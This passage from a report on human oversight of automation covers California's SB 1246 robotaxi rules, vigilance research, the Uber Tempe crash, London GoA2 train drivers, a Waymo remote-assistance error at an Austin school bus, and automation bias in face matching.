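Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a public hearing about that power cut that her city's responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars, Futurism reported. Remote staff cannot always relieve the responders, because a car with a flat battery cannot be moved remotely. Some of the Waymo cars stranded in traffic on 4 July ran out of power and needed towing, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

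By July 2026 the federal regulator, NHTSA, was calling these cases "a clear pattern". In a letter to developers, it said it had documented driverless vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. According to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that the vehicles had failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones, and gave companies until the end of the month to present solutions.

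Morrison's letter is mostly about software. If a car recognises a fire engine and stays away, nobody needs to fetch it, which is clearly better. But he also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) quotes a Berkeley researcher, Matthew Raifman, who considered Waymo's failures foreseeable. A company that can foresee its cars getting stuck can plan to have staff nearby.

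### California's SB 1246

California law in 2026 requires companies to answer the emergency services' calls within 30 seconds but does not require them to send anyone. Conklin (2026) complained about this on behalf of the state's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. From 1 July 2028, Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will require companies to send someone. Japan already requires a remote supervisor to send someone to the scene of a crash. California's requirement will also cover cars that have stopped in the wrong place without crashing.

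#### Who has to come, and how soon

The enacted text of *SB 1246* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates the role of local incident technician, who goes to a vehicle on the company's behalf. The company must dispatch a technician immediately when it learns that a vehicle has crashed or become immobilised and needs help on site, is obstructing traffic or emergency access, or is creating a hazard. It must also do so when an emergency official or a 911 dispatcher asks. The technician must have the authority and ability to move or tow the vehicle.

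Technicians may work for the company or for a contractor. The contractor must either employ at least 50 technicians or use tow operators that already have an arrangement with the police or a transport agency. So a small robotaxi company could rely on an established towing network and would not need its own depot in every district.

The law sets no deadline for arrival. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an early version of the bill required a technician to arrive within 10 minutes, and an amended version required arrival within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time. The final law leaves it to the Department of Motor Vehicles to adopt guidelines on reasonable response times, which have not yet been written. The department must consider how many vehicles a company has in the area and whether it could respond to several incidents at once. The law is right to require this,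 as the example of the ten trains suggests.

The amendments also loosened the staffing ratio, from one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles to one for every five. Infobae puts Waymo's Bay Area fleet at about 1,200 cars. With all of them in service, the company would have needed 400 people on duty in that region under the first ratio and 240 under the second. In February it had about 70 for its entire fleet. The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, objected that the ratio ignored how often vehicles need help. The objection is correct, and any fixed ratio is a poor measure of safety for the same reasons.

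The enacted law instead requires enough remote staff to respond immediately to "all calls or incidents for which their support is requested". If that includes requests from the cars themselves, a queue like the one during the power cut would violate the law. But the law makes an exception for wider failures of the mobile network, which a company might well invoke after a blackout.

#### When the 30 minutes start

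Under the statute, a court may impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that is still interfering with an emergency or police operation 30 minutes after an emergency official requests a technician. News reports generally describe a stricter rule, in which companies will face penalties when their vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

The table applies this rule to incidents from before the law, as if they had all happened in California after July 2028.

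| Incident | Duration | Could the $10,000 penalty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo car in an ambulance's way after the Austin shooting | Under 3 minutes | No |
| Vehicle stranded near the Redwood City fire | About 30 minutes for an officer to reach and move it | Probably not, even if the officer had requested a technician at the start |
| Waymo car that blocked an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut | Delayed the ambulance by 40 minutes | Yes, if the car stayed in the way for more than 30 minutes after a request |
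| Waymo car that blocked a public transport vehicle the same day | 41 minutes | Not for delaying the passengers alone |

The 30-minute period starts only when someone requests a technician, so it never starts if an officer moves the car without asking for one. First responders will have to make the request early, while they are busy with the emergency, for their city to have any chance of imposing a penalty. Thirty minutes is also a very long wait for a patient in an ambulance.

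A second penalty may matter more in practice. A court can impose up to $5,000 for each failure to dispatch a technician immediately or to give legally required notices, and no 30-minute limit applies. In the transport case in the table, a company that had sent nobody could face this smaller penalty. City attorneys and county counsel can bring the cases, and the money goes to their city or county. The court must consider how serious the violation was and whether it was repeated, and may also consider circumstances outside the company's control.

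#### System-wide failures and cars without a steering wheel

When a failure in a shared system, such as software or communications, disables a substantial number of a company's vehicles, the company must immediately tell the local authorities where those vehicles are and what condition they are in. It must also send technicians, where appropriate, to any it cannot recover remotely. During the San Francisco power cut, such a notice would have helped dispatchers route ambulances around the stationary cars and might have reduced the time they spent on hold.

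It is unclear whether that event would count. The power cut began outside Waymo's systems, but the cars stopped because they were all waiting for the same remote assistants, which looks like a failure of a shared operational system. Cars stuck in holiday crowds fit the definition less well. The duty to send technicians to individual cars would still apply in both cases.

If a commercial vehicle has no manual controls, the law also requires that remote staff be able to move it as officials direct, put it in neutral so that officials can push it, or switch it off and keep it still. If none of this gets it out of the way, a technician or tow truck must come. The department may not permit a vehicle that fails these requirements. For a company that wants to run thousands of vehicles, that is a stronger sanction than a $10,000 penalty.

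#### Remote drivers, but not remote assistants

Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid for driving in California. In its findings at the start of the act, the legislature says that people who provide "remote input" must also be in the country. But the section that imposes the duty mentions only drivers, and the act separately defines a remote assistant as someone who gives a vehicle information or advice without driving it.

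Waymo can therefore keep using its assistants in the Philippines, as long as they only assist, and Tesla's remote drivers already work in the United States, so neither company seems likely to have to move anyone. California still has not addressed Senator Markey's complaint about assistants abroad.

#### How the companies responded

Waymo and Zoox said they would comply, according to Infobae. The law firm Holland & Knight, writing in Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), notes that developers did not actively support the bill and that amendments appear to have met at least some of their concerns. This seems to understate the changes, which removed the ten-minute deadline and the staffing ratio, the two provisions that would have cost a large fleet the most. Unions, first responders and local governments supported the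 bill throughout. The act's reference to protecting transport workers suggests that the unions also had jobs in mind.

Each company did accept a duty to send the Department of Motor Vehicles quarterly records of how quickly its technicians arrived and how it handled obstructions, crashes and system-wide failures. The department must publish summary statistics for each company, so from 2028 a city will be able to compare response times without asking the companies for them. The act does not require companies to reveal how often their cars request remote help.

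## Whether people who watch automation notice its failures

Technicians and remote staff can help a vehicle only after someone or something has detected a problem. If the software misses it, the person monitoring the vehicle has to notice it, such as the safety driver in a test car or the driver of a GoA2 train. These people may watch for hours without having to act, and then have only seconds to react.

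### Half an hour at the clock

The Royal Air Force suspected that its radar operators became less attentive during a watch, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this in the laboratory. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer step round a clock-like dial and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

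Later experiments found the same pattern. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories where about 30 targets an hour appeared in a known place. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from roughly 70% to slightly above 50%, after 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

The earlier example of metro doors assumed that a person would miss 1 trapping in 10. If the person missed 1 in 4, as the best of these three groups did by the end, undetected trappings would rise from 0.010 to 0.025 a year. That is above the target of 0.02, even if the person's mistakes were independent of the detector's. The assumption of 1 in 10 was therefore not cautious, although a trapped coat may be easier to see than a laboratory signal.

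People may detect fewer targets because they are less able to distinguish them from the background, because they need to be surer before reporting one, or because they have stopped looking. Signal detection theory, which researchers began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates the first two, called sensitivity and the criterion, by comparing the targets a person reports with their false alarms.

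The table gives an invented example in which each of these changes has the same effect on detections. In the first row, sensitivity is two standard deviations and the criterion is midway between target and background. The criterion rises by half a standard deviation in the second row, and sensitivity falls to one standard deviation in the third.

| Change during the watch | Targets reported | False alarms, as a share of non-targets |
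|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% |
| The person needs to be surer before reporting | 69% | 7% |
| The person gets worse at telling targets from the background | 69% | 31% |
| The person stops looking 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

An operator that records only successful detections cannot tell a monitor who hesitates to report failures from one who has stopped looking, but the two need different remedies. Promising not to punish false alarms might help the first but would do nothing for the second. Research has not settled which problem matters most. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Broadbent and Gregory found no loss of sensitivity in the 1960s, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a consistent loss.

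### Why a more reliable system is harder to watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they cannot automate. Operators have to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. They also have to take over when the system cannot handle the situation, which is likely to be when the task is hardest. Taking over requires skill, but operators get little practice while the automation works. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

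Suppose a person monitors a system for 1,500 hours a year. Every failure begins with a warning sign, such as a slight swerve, but a similar sign also appears once an hour when nothing is wrong.

| Average time between failures | Failures the monitor meets in a year | Warning signs that mean a real failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 150 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 hours | 15 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 hours | 1.5 | 1 in 1,001 |

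The monitor practises taking over about three times a week with the least reliable system, but only once every eight months with the most reliable. A swerve by the least reliable system gives the monitor good reason for concern, whereas reacting to every swerve by the most reliable would mean 1,000 unnecessary interventions for each useful one. Ignoring most of the latter's swerves is therefore a reasonable response to experience, but it is dangerous when the system does fail.

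Experiments support the claim about expectation. *The vigilance decrement* describes a study by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were rarer, people detected a smaller share of them and gave fewer false alarms.

A more reliable system can still be safer overall. A monitor who missed 10% of the least reliable system's failures would leave 15 a year undetected, while one who missed half of the most reliable system's failures would leave 0.75. But the second monitor would catch only 0.75 failures a year, compared with 135 for the first, so the operator would be paying the same wage for much less protection.

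#### Steady automation and other work

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested whether people watch automation less carefully when its reliability is constant. Participants did other tasks while an automated system monitored a simulated system for them. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures. The researchers called this complacency, which in this field means checking a system too little because it usually works.

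When monitoring was their only task, however, participants detected failures very efficiently, and varying the automation's reliability made no difference. Complacency therefore seems to depend partly on having other tasks. Someone with several tasks has to decide where to look, and can easily neglect a system that behaves predictably.

This result complicates the view that people cannot monitor machines. But it is hard to apply to a working day, because people whose only task is monitoring have a strong incentive to find something else to do.

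### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which does not assign legal liability, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

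| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicted no collision | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round it | Kept looking down |
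| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay before any braking | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Had her eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged as she took over | Began to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

#### Why the software did not brake

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not tell that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

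Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for hazards that did not exist. The car gave no alert when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision by the end of the delay, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the safety driver to handle such emergencies.

The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

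#### What the safety driver was doing

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for nearly 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road.

Nineteen minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the safety driver took control three seconds later. But the software gave no alert of the failure that killed Herzberg until a fifth of a second before impact, so the safety driver had to notice the danger unprompted. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

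The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, so she had reason to expect another uneventful trip. But the vigilance decrement cannot explain why she placed the phone in the console before the drive began. The crash is therefore better evidence of what can happen when nobody checks on an operator than of how long a conscientious operator can concentrate.

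#### One safety driver instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other followed the car's path on a laptop and recorded unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the person at the wheel and installed a tablet that made recording easier. Uber told investigators that the change let it increase the number of test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two safety drivers.

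The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a safeguard and given the remaining operator more to do when it took the second operator out of the car. A second operator might have seen Herzberg, and would almost certainly have noticed that the other was watching a television show.

Uber also had a camera pointed at the safety driver, but its staff rarely checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 people breaking the ban on using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Those violations should have prompted Uber to check everyone, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. Nobody had reprimanded her, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

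### Who took the blame

In March 2019, a prosecutor in Yavapai County, Arizona, decided that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

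The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like Vasquez's a "moral crumple zone". The person nearest the accident takes the blame, despite having had only limited control over the automated system. This protects the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

The case fits Elish's idea in several ways. Vasquez was not the person who designed the software to delay braking, switched off Volvo's system or removed the second safety driver. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. It describes the car as Level 3, which would mean she only had to respond to alerts. If so, an alert 0.2 seconds before impact would have been useless and the case for blaming her would have been weak.

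But Vasquez bore some responsibility, because Uber required its safety drivers to watch the road continuously and she could have put her phone away. BusinessLIVE (2023) quoted the county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, as saying that Vasquez was "responsible for the operation of a vehicle on our city streets". Elish's idea applies more clearly to a monitor who tries to watch but still misses something after an uneventful hour.

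The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs. The criminal case concerned only whether the operator had broken the law, so convicting her could not correct Uber's decisions about staffing and software.

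### Drivers of automated trains

Between stations, the GoA2 drivers on many London Underground lines do a similar job to safety drivers. At each station, they also check camera pictures of the platform before starting the train.

*Investigating Human Error Within GoA-2 Metro Lines* (Hunter and McDermid, 2022) describes two accidents from 2018. At Notting Hill Gate, the doors trapped a passenger as she boarded, and the train dragged her about 75 metres along the platform and 15 metres into the tunnel. On the Jubilee line, a train ran for 56 seconds with ten doorways open and reached 62 km/h, but nobody fell out.

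The Jubilee line driver told investigators that he had "zoned out" and made "rushed decisions" while dealing with a door fault. They thought that suddenly going from having little to do to having a lot had probably made it harder for him to cope, along with fatigue, low blood sugar or both. In the Notting Hill Gate case, investigators cited research on how repetitive work can lead people to respond automatically, which makes them faster but less attentive. Both accidents began with the doors, for which the drivers were still responsible. Automation may therefore have affected how well the drivers did their remaining work, as well as how well they watched the train.

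Hunter and McDermid attribute both accidents to microsleeps, or very brief periods of sleep. The passages they quote from the investigations support lapses of attention more clearly than sleep. They also define microsleep by a high score on a sleepiness scale, which measures how sleepy someone feels and cannot establish that the person fell asleep.

They also cite experiments by Brandenburger and Naumann in which the time drivers needed to take over increased more steeply over the day at GoA2 than when they drove by hand. This is more direct evidence that automation slows the driver's response, but Hunter and McDermid point out that the trials tested intense monotony over a short period. Years of ordinary shifts could have a different effect.

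Newer European research provides less direct evidence. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, expect GoA2 to expose drivers to boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. They base this on a desk analysis of drivers' tasks in Sweden, without measuring how many failures drivers missed.

In their Dutch simulation, drivers and control staff in separate rooms ran a line together at GoA2. The main finding was that the control staff's workload rose because information from the automated trains did not fit their existing traffic-management system and procedures. Automation can thus leave drivers with too little to do and give control staff more work, which is close to what the drivers' union ASLEF feared for unattended trains.

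### How well the remedies work

In Mackworth's experiments, telling monitors to concentrate, the simplest remedy, had no effect on the decline in their performance. Interruptions and feedback on how they were doing reduced or eliminated the decline.

#### Attention monitoring

After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person at the wheel looks away from the road for several seconds. It also sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. The chime gives the person immediate feedback, but only on where they are looking, whereas Mackworth's participants received feedback on how well they detected targets.

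In the Tempe crash, such a system would probably have given Vasquez about one second to look up, understand the danger and brake. Her last glance away from the road began about six seconds before impact, so a chime set to sound after three seconds would have left about three seconds to impact. On the NTSB's figures, the car could have stopped in time only if full braking began at least two seconds before impact.

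The earlier warnings would probably have mattered more. Seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds, and each could have set off the chime. A supervisor who received a report of the 26.5-second glance would have had 23 minutes to call her in.

The NTSB said these changes, together with the return of a second person, "begin to address" the weaknesses in Uber's oversight, but it gave no figures showing whether safety drivers detected more hazards. A camera that tracks gaze cannot detect when someone facing the road is thinking about something else. It should work best at catching people who are looking at phones and videos, which is still worthwhile because even Uber's occasional checks had caught 18 people using their phones.

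#### Shorter shifts and breaks

Breaks have better experimental support. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 study by Jenkins in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. McCormack found in the same year that response times improved after an interruption, and improved more after a longer one.

Uber's new rules limit people to four hours at the wheel per shift, with a compulsory break after two hours instead of four and a half. This is an improvement, but in the laboratory, people's detections fell within the first half-hour. In a simulator, drivers of a partially automated car also detected fewer hazards over the course of a 40-minute drive. A break every two hours may reduce fatigue without preventing much of the early decline.

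Neither rule would have required Vasquez to stop before the crash, because she had been driving for only about 45 minutes. To prevent the early decline, a company would have to interrupt the watch much more often, perhaps by having two people swap places.

#### Two-person crews

A British trial of an automated bus in 2023 used this arrangement. Two experienced bus drivers were on board for most journeys and, on the first route, took turns of one or two hours at the wheel. Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst interviewed all six drivers for *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (2024). None reported difficulty concentrating, and on the first route most thought they could work longer than two hours. The buses ran for 12 weeks in total without an accident or near miss.

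These results are encouraging, but they cannot separate the effect of the second person from those of short turns, experienced drivers and the novelty of the work. The researchers did not measure where the drivers looked or how quickly they took over. People are also poor judges of their own alertness, as the studies of newly woken pilots showed.

Adding a second person does not halve the number of missed failures, because both people have seen the system work well and may have stopped expecting trouble. A second person is more certain to help against misconduct such as phone use, which a colleague can easily see. Giving that person another job, such as recording events on a laptop, makes them less useful for keeping watch. Uber's revised procedure has the passenger-seat specialist both keep watch and record events.

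#### Planned active tasks

Hunter and McDermid propose giving GoA2 drivers more work to make the job less monotonous. They think this may be the cheapest and most effective solution short of moving to GoA3, but they call their analysis preliminary and have not tested the idea.

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants became complacent when they had other tasks and detected failures very well when they did not. An extra task is therefore likely to help only if it keeps the person's attention on what they are meant to watch. Filling in reports on a screen would draw their attention away. Driving by hand between some stations would hold it and would also preserve the skill that Bainbridge worried operators would lose.

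Driving by hand carries its own risk, since people make mistakes that the automation might avoid. An operator could introduce some manual driving on half its trains and compare how quickly the two groups of drivers respond to simulated obstructions during the automated sections. Without such a comparison, the operator would be guessing that the benefit outweighs the extra risk.

### Do monitors prevent crashes?

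The evidence that people are poor at noticing automation's failures comes largely from artificial tasks and from investigations of accidents in which a monitor failed. When a safety driver brakes in time, there may be no accident to investigate.

Monitors sometimes act when the software has not. In one incident before the Tempe crash, an Uber safety driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the test car's lane, and hit a parked car. Uber recorded this as a crash, but the safety driver may well have prevented a worse one. The results for participants who had only one task in the 1993 experiment are further evidence that people can detect failures reliably, at least for the length of an experiment.

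Companies that test automated vehicles can count how often safety drivers take over, but a large number doesn't prove that the drivers are needed, because some takeovers don't prevent an accident. In the British bus trial, drivers sometimes took control in heavy traffic to spare passengers sudden braking or swerving, or to keep to the timetable.

Counts of interventions and crashes do not show whether monitors made a fleet safer. Suppose two fleets each record 100 interventions and five crashes in a year. In the first fleet, 50 of the interventions prevented a crash. In the second, the monitors intervened out of caution, and the software would have handled every situation safely without them.

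A falling number of interventions is just as ambiguous. In the British trial, Flower and colleagues found that drivers intervened less for safety reasons as they came to trust the bus. The drivers also thought the technology had improved, and they may have been right, but complacency would also have reduced the number.

To find out how many crashes monitors prevent, a company would have to simulate what the vehicle would have done each time if the monitor had not intervened, much as Volvo simulated its braking system after the Tempe crash. To calculate the share of dangerous failures that monitors catch, it would also have to search its recordings for those they missed that ended harmlessly by luck.

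Companies could also test their monitors directly. Uber's trainees practised on a closed course with motorised dummy pedestrians, but someone in training expects a dummy to appear. A better test would be to bring experienced safety drivers back to the course for an apparently routine drive, let the automation run without incident for an hour, and then have it fail to brake for a dummy.

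## Whether people who check a single machine output correct it

When a remote assistant answers a car's question or a border officer examines one doubtful match, the software has already directed their attention to the possible failure. They can still give the wrong answer, especially if the picture is poor or the software has suggested an answer.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and the two stop arms on its driver's side were extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and to stay stopped.

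According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same, but there was no crash.

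The software had correctly stopped the car and sent the right question to a person, whose answer removed that safeguard when it was supposed to add another. If nobody had answered, the car might have stayed where it was, although Waymo's cars can also resolve a question without human help while they wait.

#### What the assistant could see

The NTSB's preliminary account does not describe the assistant's screen or give the time between the question and the answer. Waymo (2024) says its assistants can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D view of what the car perceives. The morning was clear and bright, so if the cameras were working, the assistant could probably have seen the signals.

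The assistant's mistake may be excusable. The three cars in the lane beside the bus drove between it and the Waymo car, and may have briefly hidden the stop arms. The assistant may also have seen other drivers carrying on and assumed that the bus was not loading. Rewinding the video would have helped the assistant check for the stop arms, but it takes a few seconds, and Waymo assesses its assistants partly on how long they take.

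The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence. The assistant was in Michigan, so they very probably did. The case is therefore poor evidence for the senator's objection to staff in the Philippines. It better supports the view that having a licence does not prevent this kind of mistake.

#### What investigators have found since

A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software for a different fault involving school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and moved off to clear the road. Waymo finished updating its 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025. The report does not mention remote assistance, and an update that stops a car from moving off by itself would not necessarily stop it from acting on a remote assistant's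 wrong answer.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB is also investigating a Waymo car that passed a school bus there on 25 March. The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause for the January case, but when it opened that investigation in January, it expected to finish in 12 to 14 months, or early 2027.

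Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, and that he was confident they did better than human drivers. Five human drivers passed the same bus on East Oltorf Street, so it is fair to compare the two. But his comparison covers the software and the assistants together. To judge the assistants alone, an investigator would need to know how often they receive questions from the cars about a bus's signals and how often they answer wrongly, and citations don't show either.

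### How late an answer can be

Markey's office also wondered whether a slow connection had given the assistant outdated pictures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the company's median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. This includes only the time a message spends in transit, not the time a person needs to understand the scene.

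If an assistant takes six seconds to look at the pictures and answer, sending the pictures and returning the answer brings the total to 6.3 seconds from Michigan and 6.5 seconds from the Philippines. Moving the work to the United States would shorten the wait by about 3%. A second look at the video would add far more time than the extra distance does.

Transmission delay matters much more to a remote driver. With a delay of 250 milliseconds, a remote driver would see a car travelling at 35 mph, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street, nearly four metres behind its real position. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but the office found no study or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

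The other companies' figures are hard to compare. Nuro reported a one-way delay of 200 milliseconds. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the assistant and 80 in the other direction. May Mobility's delay is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but can reach 500, while Zoox gave a worst case of 333. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Waymo's medians don't show how long the slowest messages take, and those are the most likely to cause trouble. McNamara wrote that assistants must escalate if the delay becomes significant, and that a car without a stable connection will look for a safe place to pull over.

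An answer can be out of date by the time the car acts on it, because the assistant needs time to think. A bus that has just stopped may switch on its red lights during those six seconds, after the assistant has looked but before the car moves. The software therefore has to check the scene again before acting on any answer. In Austin, the stop arms were still out when the car went past, so a correct answer would still have been correct at that point. Delay therefore does not explain the mistake, unless the pictures were many seconds old.

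### Why the car accepted a false answer

All seven companies that replied to Markey said their software would ignore dangerous advice. Nalevanko made one of the broadest claims, that a Zoox vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office argues that the school bus case casts doubt on such assurances.

The assurances are easiest to believe when an assistant suggests a path, because the car's sensors can detect an obstacle without the assistant's help. Waymo gives the example of a car that waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

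Answering "No" to a question about a school bus's signals is a factual claim. The software can check that claim only against its own reading of the lights and stop arms, and it had just referred that reading to a person. A collision check would not have helped either, because the lane past the bus was clear. Drivers have to stop for a school bus because a child may run out from behind it, and sensors cannot detect a child who has not yet appeared.

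Software could still treat the answer as evidence and not as the final word. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that the signals are on, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 1 time in 100. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on falls to about 2.3%:

(0.7 × 0.01) ÷ (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 0.023.

About 1 in 43 of these answers would send a car past a bus that was loading. If assistants were wrong 1 time in 10, the figure would be about 1 in 5. These numbers are invented, and the designer needs real ones to decide whether a single "No" is enough. Waiting for a bus takes a minute or so, but passing one that is loading can kill a child, so it would be reasonable for the car to accept "Yes" immediately and require more evidence for "No".

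Other companies' assistants often start from an answer the software has proposed. A Motional vehicle sends its planned manoeuvre for approval, and a Zoox assistant can see the vehicle's planned actions. Starting from a proposal speeds up the work but may also make people more likely to agree with it. None of the companies has published an experiment on this, but psychologists have studied the same problem in people who compare faces.

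### Choosing among faces that software has selected

When someone applies for a passport, software can search existing passport photographs for the same face under another name. It shows the closest matches to a member of staff, who decides whether any of them is the applicant.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of this task with a system that screens Australian passport applications. Each participant compared a photograph with a list of eight candidates that the software had picked from a large database. Students made errors on more than 50% of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than the students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, were about 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

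These error rates are worse than in most earlier face-matching studies, partly because the software searches a huge collection for people who resemble the applicant. The wrong candidates are therefore unusually good lookalikes. The person checking gets the cases that are hardest to judge, as with the trappings that a metro's door detector misses.

If the software put a fraudster's earlier passport on the list 95% of the time, and staff picked it out half the times it appeared, the system would catch fewer than half of the frauds. A passport agency that quoted only the software's accuracy would greatly overstate its protection.

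Comparing a photograph with a person standing at the desk is easier, but still far from reliable. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues found that officers wrongly accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was not related to how long officers had done the job. An airport choosing staff to check its gates should therefore test how well candidates match faces rather than rely on their years of service.

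### When the software shows its answer

White and colleagues required participants to choose a face without telling them that any particular one was correct. At many gates, the checker also sees the software's result.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how seeing an earlier decision affects people's judgements. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Some first saw an earlier decision, "same" or "different", and were told that it came from a computer or from another person. Others saw no earlier decision.

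The label shifted people's ratings by a full step on the response scale. The shift was the same whether volunteers were told the decision came from a computer or a person, even though they said they trusted people less at this task. They distinguished matching from non-matching pairs equally well with and without labels, so they had not stopped looking at the faces. The label instead changed their criterion, which is how much resemblance they needed before calling a pair a match.

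An officer may look just as carefully as before and still reach a different conclusion. This differs somewhat from the usual meaning of automation bias, which suggests an officer who lazily approves whatever the screen shows. Telling officers to concentrate would probably not help much.

#### A calculation of the harm and the benefit

Signal detection theory can be used to estimate the effect of such a shift. Suppose an unaided checker correctly judges about 84% of matching pairs and the same share of non-matching pairs, and a label shifts the checker's criterion by half a standard deviation in favour of the software's answer. The half standard deviation is an assumption, because Howard and colleagues measured the shift on their own scale.

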